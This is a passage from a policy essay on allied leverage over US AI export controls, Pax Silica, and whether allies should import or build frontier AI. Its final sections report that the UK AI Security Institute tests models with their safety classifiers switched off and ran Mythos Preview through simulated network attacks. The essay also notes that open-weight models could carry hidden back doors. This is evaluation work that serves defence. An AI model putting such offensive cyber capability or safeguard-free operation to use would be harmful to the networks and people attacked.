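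European officials still worry about the precedent. Poland would have faced a limit on buying chips made in a Taiwanese factory, with Korean memory and circuits printed by a Dutch machine. The United States, rather than any of these suppliers, set the limit. It could do so because an American company designed the chips and American tools helped to make them.

On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued controls to stop companies headquartered in China and other countries of concern from using advanced American chips in third countries, according to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026). An allied data-centre operator may therefore have to turn away Chinese customers even if its own government would let it serve them, though some exemptions remain, according to IO+.

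### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate supply chains for AI, including chips, critical minerals and energy. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed the founding declaration with the United States. KBS World's *Pax Silica* reports that the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended the summit without signing. The signatories promised to keep supplies to the AI industry stable, reduce "coercive" dependencies and respond together to unfair practices such as dumping. They also agreed to cooperate on software platforms, data infrastructure, semiconductors and mineral refining.

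None of this is legally binding. Some commentators nevertheless see Pax Silica as a club whose members could enforce chokepoints against outsiders, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis of India's membership (2026). China would be the obvious target. Such a club gives its members no corresponding way to pressure the United States, which leads it.

European governments disagreed about joining Pax Silica. In spring 2026, EU member states refused the European Commission's request to open talks on membership, while Greece and Sweden joined on their own, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Οι ΗΠΑ πιέζουν την ΕΕ για ένταξη στο Pax Silica* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of the initiative, was meanwhile saying that the EU's AI Act killed innovation. The Commission signed for the EU in June. France was among the strongest sceptics and described the initiative as an attempt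 to "colonize Europe", according to Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that relays a Euronews report. By November, Pax Silica had 26 signatories.

The Netherlands had more to offer than most new members of Pax Silica. Gore-Langton's *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (2026) reports that foreign trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma signed the pact on 23 June, during a visit on which he also lobbied against the MATCH Act. Eleven days earlier, Washington had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) lists the benefits the Dutch expected, mainly joint research, investment and a forum for negotiation. As far as is publicly known, they did not obtain a promise on the MATCH Act or on access to models.

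The government may reasonably have thought that goodwill would do more against the bill than confrontation, and the bill had still not passed five months later. But the signing is a reason not to assume that a state with a monopoly will bargain hard.

### The San Francisco declaration

In November 2026 the United States proposed turning Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. Key4biz's *Pax Silica, l’UE frena l'ampliamento del patto voluto dagli USA*, an Italian account based on Euronews reporting, describes three main European objections to the American draft.

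Some governments found terms such as "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" too vague. They wanted objective criteria because Washington could otherwise use these terms to justify new restrictions and ask allies to copy them. They cited the diffusion rule as an example.

The Commission also objected to the word "superintelligence" and proposed a footnote. President Trump had ordered the US government in September to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The EU's AI Act already defines artificial intelligence, so a different term in an international text could make it unclear what the EU had agreed to.

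The third concern was regulatory autonomy. Washington wanted a working group on rules that favour innovation, and European officials feared it would use the group to press for changes to the AI Act.

On 11 November EU governments authorised the Commission to negotiate. Four days later the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners: Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. No EU country signed that day. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign the following week, according to UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration*, which cites the Financial Times. It is not clear whether they did.

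Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the published text, which fully meets one of the three objections. A footnote explains that some participants use "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence.

The definitions are still broad. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials, knowledge and components that, if acquired by "hostile actors", would give them a meaningful military advantage or undue economic leverage over the signatories. This could cover an EUV machine, a bottle of photoresist or an engineer's know-how. There is no list of technologies and no procedure for deciding disputed cases.

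On regulation, the declaration only provides for working groups and does not say what they will do. In an accompanying statement, the State Department proposes five, including one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks", so the EU could sign the declaration and still face the discussion it wanted to avoid. According to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency WAM, participants discussed what the groups could deliver within six months.

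The signatories also recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". An ally could quote this phrase if Washington closed off another model, but it appears in the preamble and creates no commitment. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* notes that the declaration provides no money, starts no new factories and guarantees Europe no share of production. Allies have thus agreed to protect the supply chain together without securing access to the models that depend on it.

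### When a threat to withhold supplies is credible

Allies could in principle ask for more in return by threatening to stop supplying chips and chipmaking equipment. Forethought, a research organisation studying the effects of advanced AI, suggests that middle powers should trade chips for model access and be ready to turn to China if the United States refuses. It concedes that threatening to redirect chips to China is far outside what governments currently consider acceptable.

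Suppose Washington has cut an ally off from frontier models, and the ally is deciding whether to carry out a threat to stop exports. Using invented numbers in arbitrary units, losing access does the ally 20 units of harm. Stopping exports does it 10 units of harm, through lost sales and other damage, and makes Washington restore access with probability *p*.

- If the ally does nothing, it loses 20.
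- If it stops exports, it pays 10 and still loses 20 with probability 1 − *p*. Its expected loss is 10 + 20(1 − *p*), or 30 − 20*p*.

The ally loses 20 if it accepts the loss of access. If it stops exports instead, its expected loss is 30 − 20*p*, where *p* is the chance of success, so stopping exports is better only if *p* is greater than one half. The expected loss is 16 with a 70 percent chance of success and 24 with a 30 percent chance.

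Washington has little reason to give in to an ally's threat if it believes that carrying out the threat would leave the ally worse off, because it will expect the ally to back down. Such a threat might still seem worth trying, even at low odds, because the ally loses nothing if the threat works immediately.

The real costs depend on the case, and 20 is probably too high for a cutoff as short and limited as the one in June 2026. The cost of 10 may be too low. The Dutch government is fighting hard to protect ASML's sales to China, which make up about a fifth of the company's total. To stop the supply of American AI chips, the Dutch government would have to block deliveries to factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, which together buy most of what ASML sells outside China.

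Even if an ally's threat to stop exports is not credible today, it could become credible if frontier models became essential to the ally's economy or army. If the ally stood to lose 100 from a long exclusion from much more capable models and 30 from stopping exports, carrying out the threat would be worthwhile at any chance of success above 30 percent.

There is little direct evidence on *p*, since no ally has tried this against the United States, but two other disputes offer some indirect evidence. In July 2019, during a quarrel over compensation for wartime forced labour, Japan tightened its controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea, citing security. Korean factories kept running, and Seoul funded the development of domestic substitutes. Japan lifted the controls in 2023, after a new Korean government had proposed paying the victims with Korean money. Japan arguably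 got what it wanted, but only after almost four years and that change of government.

China got faster results in 2025, when it restricted exports of rare earths that American and European factories could not quickly replace. By November, as part of a wider truce, Washington had agreed to a one-year suspension of a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. So the United States does make concessions when a shortage quickly affects its factories. But most of the allies with chokepoints, unlike China, depend on American protection.

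An ally also has options much less damaging to itself than a full halt, such as processing licences slowly or refusing a new American request to restrict trade with China. Refusing may even be profitable, because the Netherlands earns money when ASML services machines in China. Washington wants allied help because it finds foreign companies hard to police alone. Withholding that help is probably the most usable leverage the Dutch have, but the MATCH Act would weaken it by letting Washington impose the restrictions without their agreement.

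### American counter-threats

Allied chip industries depend on American technology. ASML develops and builds the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea use equipment from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Chip designers everywhere rely heavily on American software. If an ally stopped its exports, Washington could respond by cutting off the supply of these light sources, equipment and software.

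The United States could retaliate strongly against an ally that withheld chipmaking equipment, but it could not override the ally's decision, because export controls can block sales but cannot make a Dutch company deliver a machine to Arizona. If Washington blocked ASML's supply of light sources, the company could not build EUV machines for American factories either. Both sides can stop production, so the outcome would depend largely on which could bear the stoppage longer.

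Military and trade threats favor the United States more heavily. American troops are stationed in Japan and South Korea, Taiwan buys most of its weapons from the United States, and European allies rely on American intelligence and nuclear deterrence. Washington could also raise tariffs on goods unrelated to chips. If retaliation added 6 to the ally's loss from stopping exports in the invented example, the total loss would be 16, and *p* would have to exceed 80 percent. If it added 10 or more, the threat would never be worthwhile.

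Retaliating would also hurt the United States, since its forces use bases in these countries and many of its companies sell there. It might choose a milder response than abandoning an ally. But a government that faces North Korea or Russia is unlikely to risk losing US protection over access to software.

Since the end of 2023, the EU's anti-coercion law has allowed it to respond to economic pressure with countermeasures, including export restrictions, if a large enough majority of member states agrees. The law applies when a foreign government uses trade or investment measures to force a policy change, so an American order based on security concerns about a model, like the one in June, might not qualify.

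### Installed chips and divided allies

Chips already in American data centres would keep working for years without further allied help, so an export halt would mainly slow the building of new capacity. If, for example, American computing capacity would normally double in a year, a complete year-long halt would leave American companies with the same capacity as when it began, half of what they had planned on.

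Machines in chip factories are more vulnerable than finished chips because they need maintenance. Chinese factories would degrade within an estimated 12 to 18 months without servicing, which suggests that a halt to servicing could eventually reduce production in other countries too. But a Dutch threat would work much more slowly than Washington's order of 12 June.

Allies would also find it hard to act together, though in some cases one country could cut off supply alone. Either the Netherlands, which assembles EUV machines, or Germany, which makes their mirrors, could block new machines. No single company has that power over memory chips. If only SK Hynix stopped selling, its customers would turn to Samsung and the American company Micron. South Korea would have to restrain both SK Hynix and Samsung, and Micron would still supply part of the market.

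The greater difficulty is that a state acting alone would bear all the retaliation. The Netherlands would want other allies to share the burden, but they have shown little unity so far. Greece and Sweden joined Pax Silica while the EU as a whole held back, and Japan and South Korea signed in San Francisco without the Europeans. Even the signatories have different priorities. Within days of signing, Australia agreed to hold an AI dialogue with Beijing, and Singapore's prime minister promoted AI cooperation with China, according to The Standard.

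### Delay in a close race with China

Supporters of allied leverage can answer that a threat can be useful without stopping American AI. Washington believes it is in a close race with China, so even a few months' delay could matter to it. ENISA expected open-weight models to need 9 to 12 months to catch up. If the American lead over China is about that long, a six-month shortage of new chips could erase much of it, although American developers could soften the effect by using their existing chips more efficiently.

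This reply implies that Washington is more likely to give in, but also that stopping exports would hurt the ally more. Most allied governments do not want China to overtake the United States, and Washington knows this. In the invented example, suppose the race raises *p* from 40 to 70 percent, but the ally's loss if it stops exports rises from 10 to 16 because of the harm from a stronger China. The threat would then be worthwhile only if *p* were above 80 percent, which it is not.

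A modest threat, such as refusing to tighten controls on ASML's Chinese customers, is more likely to work if the ally asks for little. Washington would probably rather risk a delay than give up its power to restrict dangerous models, but it might agree to give an ally 30 days' notice before withdrawing one, at least when there is no emergency.

Allied leverage may also shrink over time. TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona and is building more factories there, although these factories still need Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals. Forethought expects middle powers to have less influence the further the United States pulls ahead economically and militarily. Frontier models may therefore become important enough to justify a serious threat just as allies are losing the means to make one. This gives allies a reason to negotiate access terms early, while Washington still wants their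 signatures on its supply-chain agreements and their help with its controls on China.

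## Buying American AI, building an allied alternative, or combining them

Even good access terms can fail in a crisis, so each allied government also has to decide which AI to buy from American companies and which to build or host itself. European politicians usually discuss this choice as "technological sovereignty".

### Sovereignty and self-sufficiency

Technological sovereignty is a state's ability to keep essential functions running if a foreign supplier or government cuts it off. Self-sufficiency is much more demanding because it requires a state to make everything it needs at home. No country is self-sufficient in AI, including the United States, which needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories. Brookings (2026) argues that no country can separate entirely from the international research, supply chains and data that AI depends on.

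A state that imports all its gas can still be sovereign in this sense if it has full storage tanks and a second pipeline. Domestic production can also fail. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) cites a 2021 fire at the French company OVH's data centre in Strasbourg, which destroyed the data of thousands of customers because the site had no backup elsewhere. More recently, Iranian strikes disabled two of Amazon's three data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and local rules on keeping data in the country limited how much Amazon's sites abroad could help. CNAS therefore wants Washington to present sovereignty to its partners as "continuity under crisis".

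Governments also use "sovereignty" in other ways. According to CNAS, Britain's AI minister has described it as strategic leverage to secure access to the technology, while delegates from more than 100 countries adopted a declaration in February 2026 that called for "complete independence" from foreign platforms. These goals are hard to check, so a more practical test is to list a state's essential functions and ask which would continue the day after a cut-off, and for how long. The answer depends on what the supplier or its government cuts off.

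| What stops | Effect on the day after | How long the ally can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Access to an American frontier model | Work that depends on the model stops unless another model can take over | Indefinitely with a tested substitute, though with weaker results |
| American cloud servers | Every model on those servers stops, including European and open-weight ones | As long as the ally has enough servers of its own |
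| Sales of American chips | No immediate effect | Several years, while installed chips wear out and fall behind |
| New releases of open-weight models | No immediate effect | Indefinitely, but the downloaded models fall behind within months |

The test also gives different results for different functions. A tax office that uses a frontier model to draft letters can go back to having staff write them, more slowly, for a few weeks, but a cyber agency in the middle of an attack might need a replacement within an hour.

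### The case for importing

The fullest argument for buying American AI comes from Anton Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reasons as follows:

1. Middle powers need AI that is close to the best available.
2. They cannot build it themselves.
3. They can import it on terms that make the supply reasonably secure.

Leicht argues that frontier AI is needed because of three kinds of competition. Companies with weaker models may lose to foreign rivals, governments will have to process a flood of legal challenges and filings written by AI, and attackers will have near-frontier models. The security argument is the most convincing, at least for cyber defence. The economic argument relies on examples such as high-frequency trading, where microseconds decide who profits, but most industries are slower. Leicht told Reed (2026) in an interview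 that a few months' lead in research may matter little if a product takes 24 months to leave the factory, although he expects the advantage to grow as production speeds up.

He argues that middle powers cannot build frontier AI because they are short of capital, energy, chips and talent, and lack a large market that would pay for the next model. He writes that the most ambitious projects outside the United States and China promise to match the computing capacity America had a year earlier.

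Buying access through ordinary subscriptions would expose an ally to young companies' frequent changes in prices and products. Leicht wants governments to sign long-term framework agreements with developers instead. These would cover the government's own use and set conditions for developers' contracts with private companies in the country. He distinguishes three risks, each requiring different terms.

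| Risk | What could happen | Terms and preparations |
|---|---|---|
| Overcharging | Prices rise, or the customer gets a weaker version of the model | Data-centre deals that do not tie the ally to one developer, and software that works with several models |
| Throttling | The supplier moves scarce computing power to customers it prefers | Several providers in different countries, and some domestic data centres |
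| Cut-off | The supplier or its government ends access | Secure data centres and contracts for national security uses, and a weaker allied developer as a joint fallback |

Leicht's terms deal well with overcharging and throttling, but a secure data centre in an allied country only partly protects against a cut-off. If the American developer still controls the parameters, an export order can force it to switch the model off or stop supporting it. An ally would need a copy it could run without the developer's help, but a company has strong reasons not to give a foreign government its most valuable product.

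Leicht also helped write the Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), which approaches the same trade from the seller's side. It recommends that Washington focus on treaty allies and important undecided states in the Global South. It also recommends that Washington help companies form consortia, use diplomacy to find buyers and settle their concerns about sovereignty, and provide finance to reduce the risk of projects.

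The buyer and the seller want partly different things. The report's goal is for the United States to become the world's default supplier before China has a credible alternative, and it favours "durable integration". It says some exports serve American strategy badly, such as chip deals for sovereignty projects that are unlikely to succeed. Leicht's importer, by contrast, wants to be able to leave. Leicht believes the interests overlap because allies that trust a contract will buy more. That is plausible for prices and the right to switch suppliers, but less so for cut-offs, because Washington has security reasons to keep the power to withdraw a model even if it loses some sales.

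### The American AI Exports Program

Washington's offer is the American AI Exports Program, which grew out of the AI Action Plan. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, presented the details at a summit in India in February 2026. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) quotes his definition of real sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology". He advised countries to seek strategic autonomy rather than full self-sufficiency, and said they could build on American technology while keeping sensitive data within their borders.

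Kratsios announced that the Commerce Department would include partner countries' leading AI companies in the packages it promotes abroad. The Peace Corps would send technical volunteers, a new World Bank fund would help countries adopt AI, and an American standards body would work on secure, interoperable AI agents. According to an article in Lawfare, this pitch is ironic because many countries want sovereign AI precisely to depend less on the United States.

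In April, the Commerce Department published the rules in the Federal Register (2026). A consortium must offer all five layers of what the department calls the full stack: hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, security, and applications. Normally at least 51 percent of the hardware's value must come from the United States, and Americans must own and control at least 51 percent of the company that owns the model. The rules exclude companies from China and other "countries of concern", along with their open-weight models.

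Allied companies can join a consortium, but they can lead the hardware or model layer only in exceptional cases, as "national champion enterprises", and only in packages for their home country. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, gives the example of the French developer Mistral, which could be the model provider in a package for France, with American companies supplying the rest, but not in a package for Germany. The rules are looser for open-weight models, so an American company could install and support one of Mistral's published models in Germany, but that company would then hold the customer relationship.

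The department had received 78 applications by the end-of-June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). GPPi cites a Politico report that former officials had expected far more. In November the department approved 33 consortia and renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, using the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence". Several companies lead more than one consortium, so there are 19 lead companies in total, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. From 30 November, companies could also apply for support on a single foreign deal without offering every layer (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026).

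The government supports sellers by promoting their packages, reviewing their export licences faster and referring them to federal lenders, but the rules guarantee neither a licence nor a contract. As far as is publicly known, buyers get no American promise that the service will continue. In June, while companies were still preparing their applications, the government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* says the administration "set fire to its own strategy" with this order. The Commerce Department later lifted the controls but kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios.

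How much the programme adds to existing trade is also uncertain. A day before the June order, *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argued that the government should use the programme as economic statecraft and not simply approve deals that companies would make anyway. According to GPPi, the administration may lack a clear plan and be leaving the strategy to industry, or it may want to use the programme to tie countries to American technology and win concessions in other negotiations. GPPi expects the truth to lie between these explanations, and thinks the main targets are markets such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, where Chinese companies are already strong.

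CNAS recommends that American companies sell frontier capabilities to trusted markets through closed models, and offer open-weight models to customers who accept weaker performance in return for more control. This would keep the most capable systems under American control. For sensitive data, CNAS proposes confidential computing, which lets a customer use a model on a cloud company's servers without exposing the data to that company. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* predicts a similar result, with broad access to older models and selective access to the best. It compares this to arms exports, where the United States has sometimes kept its most advanced equipment and sold allies a less capable version.

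CNAS's proposals would reduce the risk that a foreign company or government reads an ally's data, but confidential computing would not keep a model available. Under this division, an ally could use the best model on servers it does not control, or run a weaker open-weight model on its own servers. The open-weight model passes the day-after test if it is good enough for the job.

### The case for building

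A few days after the June order, Leicht's *The Moonshot* described what allies would need to build their own frontier model. He argues that if the best models give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and if the United States is too volatile to rely on, then a state without its own frontier model is at the mercy of those that have one. The only proven way to make such a model is the American approach of using enormous computing power and highly paid researchers.

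Leicht still calls trade with the United States the best option, and he expects allied governments to keep managing their dependence because they will not find the political will for anything larger. His building plan is for a world in which imports fail. But the June order weakened part of his earlier case. In *Import Imperatives* he treated a cut-off as an extreme step because it would ruin the exporter's credibility. That risk can deter a government only if it considers its allies when it decides, and Leicht now writes that Washington cut them off as a side effect of a domestic security decision.

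Leicht estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years but stresses that he is confident only of the order of magnitude. His main cost items add up to roughly that amount.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity, power plants and grid improvements | $13 billion |
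| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| American AI agents that write code | $3 billion |
| Payments to voters, industries and regions that might oppose the project | $80 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

The project would cost about $125 billion a year, or 17 percent of the roughly $725 billion that, according to the Financial Times, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026. Brookings uses a similar figure, more than $700 billion for those four and Oracle, to argue that no coalition of middle powers can match American spending. Leicht thinks the comparison is misleading, because the American companies need most of their capacity to serve billions of customers and the project would at first serve almost none. He is right that the project would need less computing power, but those customers also pay for the American investment, while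 the allied project would depend on taxpayers until it had something to sell.

Defence spending offers a more encouraging comparison. European allies and Canada felt threatened and raised their core defence investment by more than $139 billion in 2025, slightly more than the $125 billion a year the project would need. But the project's funding would have to come on top of that increase, and continue for four years. The EU, Canada and Australia, which Leicht considers the most likely founders, together produce roughly $25 trillion a year, so the project would take about half a percent of their output. They could afford it, but they would have to borrow for a project with no obvious customers.

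Leicht told Reed in June that he expects the project's price to grow by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. On that estimate, a project that began at the end of 2026 would cost $600 billion.

### Chips, power, talent and governance

The estimate for chips is consistent with current hardware. It implies 5 to 6 gigawatts of power, or just under 2 kilowatts per chip with cooling and other equipment, and a little under $100,000 per chip including the building. It is harder to know whether 3 million chips would be enough. Leicht based the number on the capacity one major American developer had already scheduled, and he expects American companies to expand further. If they expand much more than he assumes, the project could still be behind when its last data centre opens. Existing allied plans are far smaller. Leicht's *Making American AI Export Promotion Work* calls it absurd to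 plan to train frontier models on 100,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, a thirtieth of the number in his own proposal.

Allies would also need American permission to buy the chips. The November 2026 rule against Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad also extended licensing to Singapore, Thailand and three other countries, according to *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Thailand is a US ally, so Washington is willing to require licences for allied destinations. It would have a motive to require them for a project meant to reproduce the models it had just restricted.

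Leicht proposes that the coalition jointly threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials if Washington blocks the chips. Nvidia needs these supplies and likes having many customers, so it would lobby for the sales to continue. Acting together would also spread American retaliation across the coalition's members. But the main chokepoint that the EU, Canada and Australia control is EUV machines, and withholding them would take a year or more to reduce chip production. During that time, the project would have no new chips. Nvidia's self-interest therefore looks like the better protection, at least while American officials do not expect the project to succeed.

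Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* modelled data centre finances and found that getting electricity quickly matters more than energy prices or taxes. A one-year delay would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. If that loss grew in proportion to size, delaying 5 or 6 gigawatts by a year would cost at least $25 billion to $30 billion. Leicht would spread the sites across countries with spare power, such as France, Finland and Australia, and he notes that Germany built liquefied gas terminals within 10 months during the 2022 energy crisis.

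His budget for electricity itself, about $3 billion, seems too low, though correcting it would hardly change the total. A load of 5.5 gigawatts uses about 48 terawatt-hours in a year, which costs $2.9 billion at $60 per megawatt-hour. If the data centres opened evenly over four years, they would use about twice that over the period, which would cost $6 billion at the same price or nearly $10 billion at $100 per megawatt-hour.

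The staff budget is also rough. Leicht allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5 million to $8 million a year, but these salaries total $3 billion to $4.8 billion over four years. Access to AI agents may be a bigger difficulty than money. Agents that write and run code already do much of the work in American laboratories, and the project would have to rent such agents from its competitors. Leicht notes that Anthropic has limited the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones.

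Governance is the weakest part of the plan. Leicht wants a company with strong technical leaders, and a senior official in each member country to handle relations with its government. Members would commit most of their money and sites in advance, in a form they could not take back, and would own shares in the result, much as European governments did with Airbus. This would discourage members from leaving, but it would also make them slower to join. Washington could offer any one of them data centres or an exemption from export controls. Leicht already doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join, and EU governments had trouble agreeing even on Pax Silica, which cost them almost nothing. (A project that the United States governed jointly with its allies would avoid American coercion, but it would not give the allies independent access.)

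If, for illustration, there is a 20 percent chance that Washington shuts allies out of frontier AI for years and an independent 30 percent chance that the allied project reaches the frontier, the project would replace lost American AI in 6 percent of cases. Ignoring any money the project earns, spending $500 billion on it would be worthwhile only if that replacement were worth more than about $8.3 trillion, a third of a year's output for the EU, Canada and Australia. If both chances were 50 percent, the replacement would have to be worth only $2 trillion. The case for building therefore depends much more on the likelihood of a long exclusion than on whether the project costs $400 billion or $600 billion.

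The blogger guywj, replying to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, praises his honesty about the cost but warns that the essay could become a case for doing nothing. Leicht does insist that a half-sized project would be worthless. He argues that a "fast-follower", a developer that stays some months behind the frontier, is no help if the United States withholds its best models and is unnecessary if it doesn't. This overlooks temporary cut-offs like the one in June 2026, when access ended suddenly and returned within three weeks. A somewhat weaker model would have been useful for those weeks, which is why Leicht himself recommended one as a joint fallback in his import essay.

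### Mistral, Helsing and the other European suppliers

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is the best-known European developer of general-purpose models and publishes the parameters of many of them. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, most of it from ASML. The four big American technology companies planned to invest about that much every day in 2026. Leicht describes Mistral and Canada's Cohere as fast-followers. He estimates that buying roughly half of the allied AI sector would cost $25 billion, but he would not build the frontier project around these companies because he thinks top researchers no longer believe in them.

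Helsing, a Munich company founded in 2021, makes military AI and attack drones. It raised €600 million in 2025 and has worked with Mistral on models for defence. Its position is stronger than Mistral's because the American lead in general-purpose models matters less for drones. A drone that has to recognise a tank needs a small, reliable model that runs without a network connection. European companies are also competitive in some other layers of the AI stack. GPPi lists Nokia, Ericsson and Schneider Electric in infrastructure, SAP in business software and Siemens in industrial applications, and reports that some of these companies are interested in joining American export consortia.

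European governments could easily harm their own economies while supporting these suppliers. Leicht warns against creating demand for weaker domestic models by forcing ministries and companies to use them. He also fears that a government with a poorly funded national project will believe it has solved the problem and put off negotiating with American suppliers. He would give these suppliers limited support without penalising foreign competitors. That seems right for most purchases, but a fallback supplier has to exist before an emergency, so governments should pay openly to maintain one, as they do for gas storage.

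### How far behind is an open-weight fallback?

An ally can also download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers. Recent estimates put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. To see what this means for cyber defence, one can use the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. On an estimate from Britain's AI Security Institute, this length doubles every 4.7 months. The frontier model's advantage is then

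2^(lag ÷ 4.7),

which is about 1.8 for a lag of 4 months and 2.8 for a lag of 7. If a frontier model can complete tasks that take an expert ten hours, the open-weight model can manage tasks of roughly three and a half to five and a half hours.

The newest American models have exceeded that trend, so the gap in cyber capability may be larger. ENISA's forecast that open-weight models would need 9 to 12 months to match the strongest cyber models implies a gap of a factor of 3.8 to 5.9. An average can also hide tasks that open-weight models can't do at all. For example, an open-weight model may sort security alerts as well as a frontier model but be completely unable to find a flaw that requires a long chain of steps.

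The hardware for such a fallback is affordable. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in 2025 that it had processed about 776 billion tokens in a day on an average of 227 servers with eight chips each. At that efficiency, NATO's reported peak of 300 billion tokens a month would need about three servers. A small operator with a larger model and uneven demand would be much less efficient, but even a hundred servers would cost tens of millions of dollars, a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier project. The servers would have to be in a data centre that the ally controls, because an open-weight model on an American company's cloud could become unavailable on the same day as the frontier model it was supposed to replace.

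The leading open-weight models are Chinese, which is a more awkward problem. China cannot switch off a copy running on a German server, but the model could contain a back door that testers might not find. Beijing could also stop publishing new models. According to CNAS, it has announced draft export controls that may signal a move away from open weights. GPPi reports that Washington has debated restricting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which could cause problems for allied companies with American branches. For military and intelligence work, an ally would do better to keep an American or European open-weight model, even a weaker one, and measure how much performance it gives up.

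### Combining imports with a reserve

Most think tank proposals combine buying and building. Brookings wants middle powers to pool their efforts and concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where security, reliability and legal control matter more than price. It argues that scattered national projects worth a few billion dollars each will change little. ICDS gives priority to military systems that European forces can use without the United States. Chatham House complains that Washington wants customers rather than partners, which is a reason to keep alternatives even where American products are better.

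Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* considers a "third stack", built on open-source models and varied hardware, as an alternative to the American and Chinese ones. It argues that this can work only if middle powers agree on common standards and combine their purchasing power. Standards are useful even without a third stack, because a hospital that can change models quickly is better off than one with a national model it cannot connect to its systems. CNAS (2025) had already urged American exporters to adopt interoperable standards so that customers could change suppliers.

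In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adopting frontier AI in their governments and economies. The EU's recent "sovereignty package" also aims to speed up adoption by European industry, according to NYU DRI's *The Sovereignty Trap and Other Lessons*. But a country that uses American models more widely has more to lose if it is cut off, so it should expand its reserve as its use grows.

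It makes sense for most allies to buy American frontier models for ordinary work and keep a smaller system under their own control for functions that must not stop. That system needs its own servers, a downloaded model and staff who have practised with it. A ministry would learn more about how well it can operate without its American models by turning them off for one day a year than by writing a strategy document. Allies could share the cost of a common European model and of testing several open-weight ones.

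This reserve would probably have been enough in June 2026, but it would not be enough if Washington cut allies off from American models for years while those models moved far ahead. Allied governments could prepare for that at modest cost by securing power connections and sites for data centres, which they could use for imported models in the meantime. They would have reason to consider the full project if a cut-off lasted for many months and their exercises showed that open-weight models could no longer do the essential work.

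## Allied testing and regulation of American models

Allies that buy American models need to know how dangerous those models are and to learn quickly when one causes harm. Allied governments can test a model by agreement with its developer, set legal conditions for selling it in their own markets, or share information about incidents in which a model causes or nearly causes harm.

| Form of influence | Example | What it can compel | Main gap |
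|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by agreement | UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | The developer can refuse or withdraw |
| Conditions on market entry | EU AI Act | Documents, access for evaluation, corrective measures, withdrawal from the EU market, fines | May not cover a model that is still in testing |
| Sharing information about incidents | UK-Canada AI security partnership | Nothing, unless a law requires reports | Governments can share only what they know |

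### How the British institute gets access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). No British law requires the companies to submit their models. They probably cooperate because they get a skilled assessment, and because customers trust a government's findings more than a company's own.

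AISI has more access to models than paying customers do. It can test some before release, and developers let it switch off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so it can see what someone who got past the safeguards could do. In the simplest tests, called capture-the-flag, an AI agent must find hidden data by exploiting a weakness in a system. AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must complete a long series of steps without help.

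### The simulated network attack

In April 2026 AISI tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit.

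Mythos Preview failed to finish AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the result shows little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

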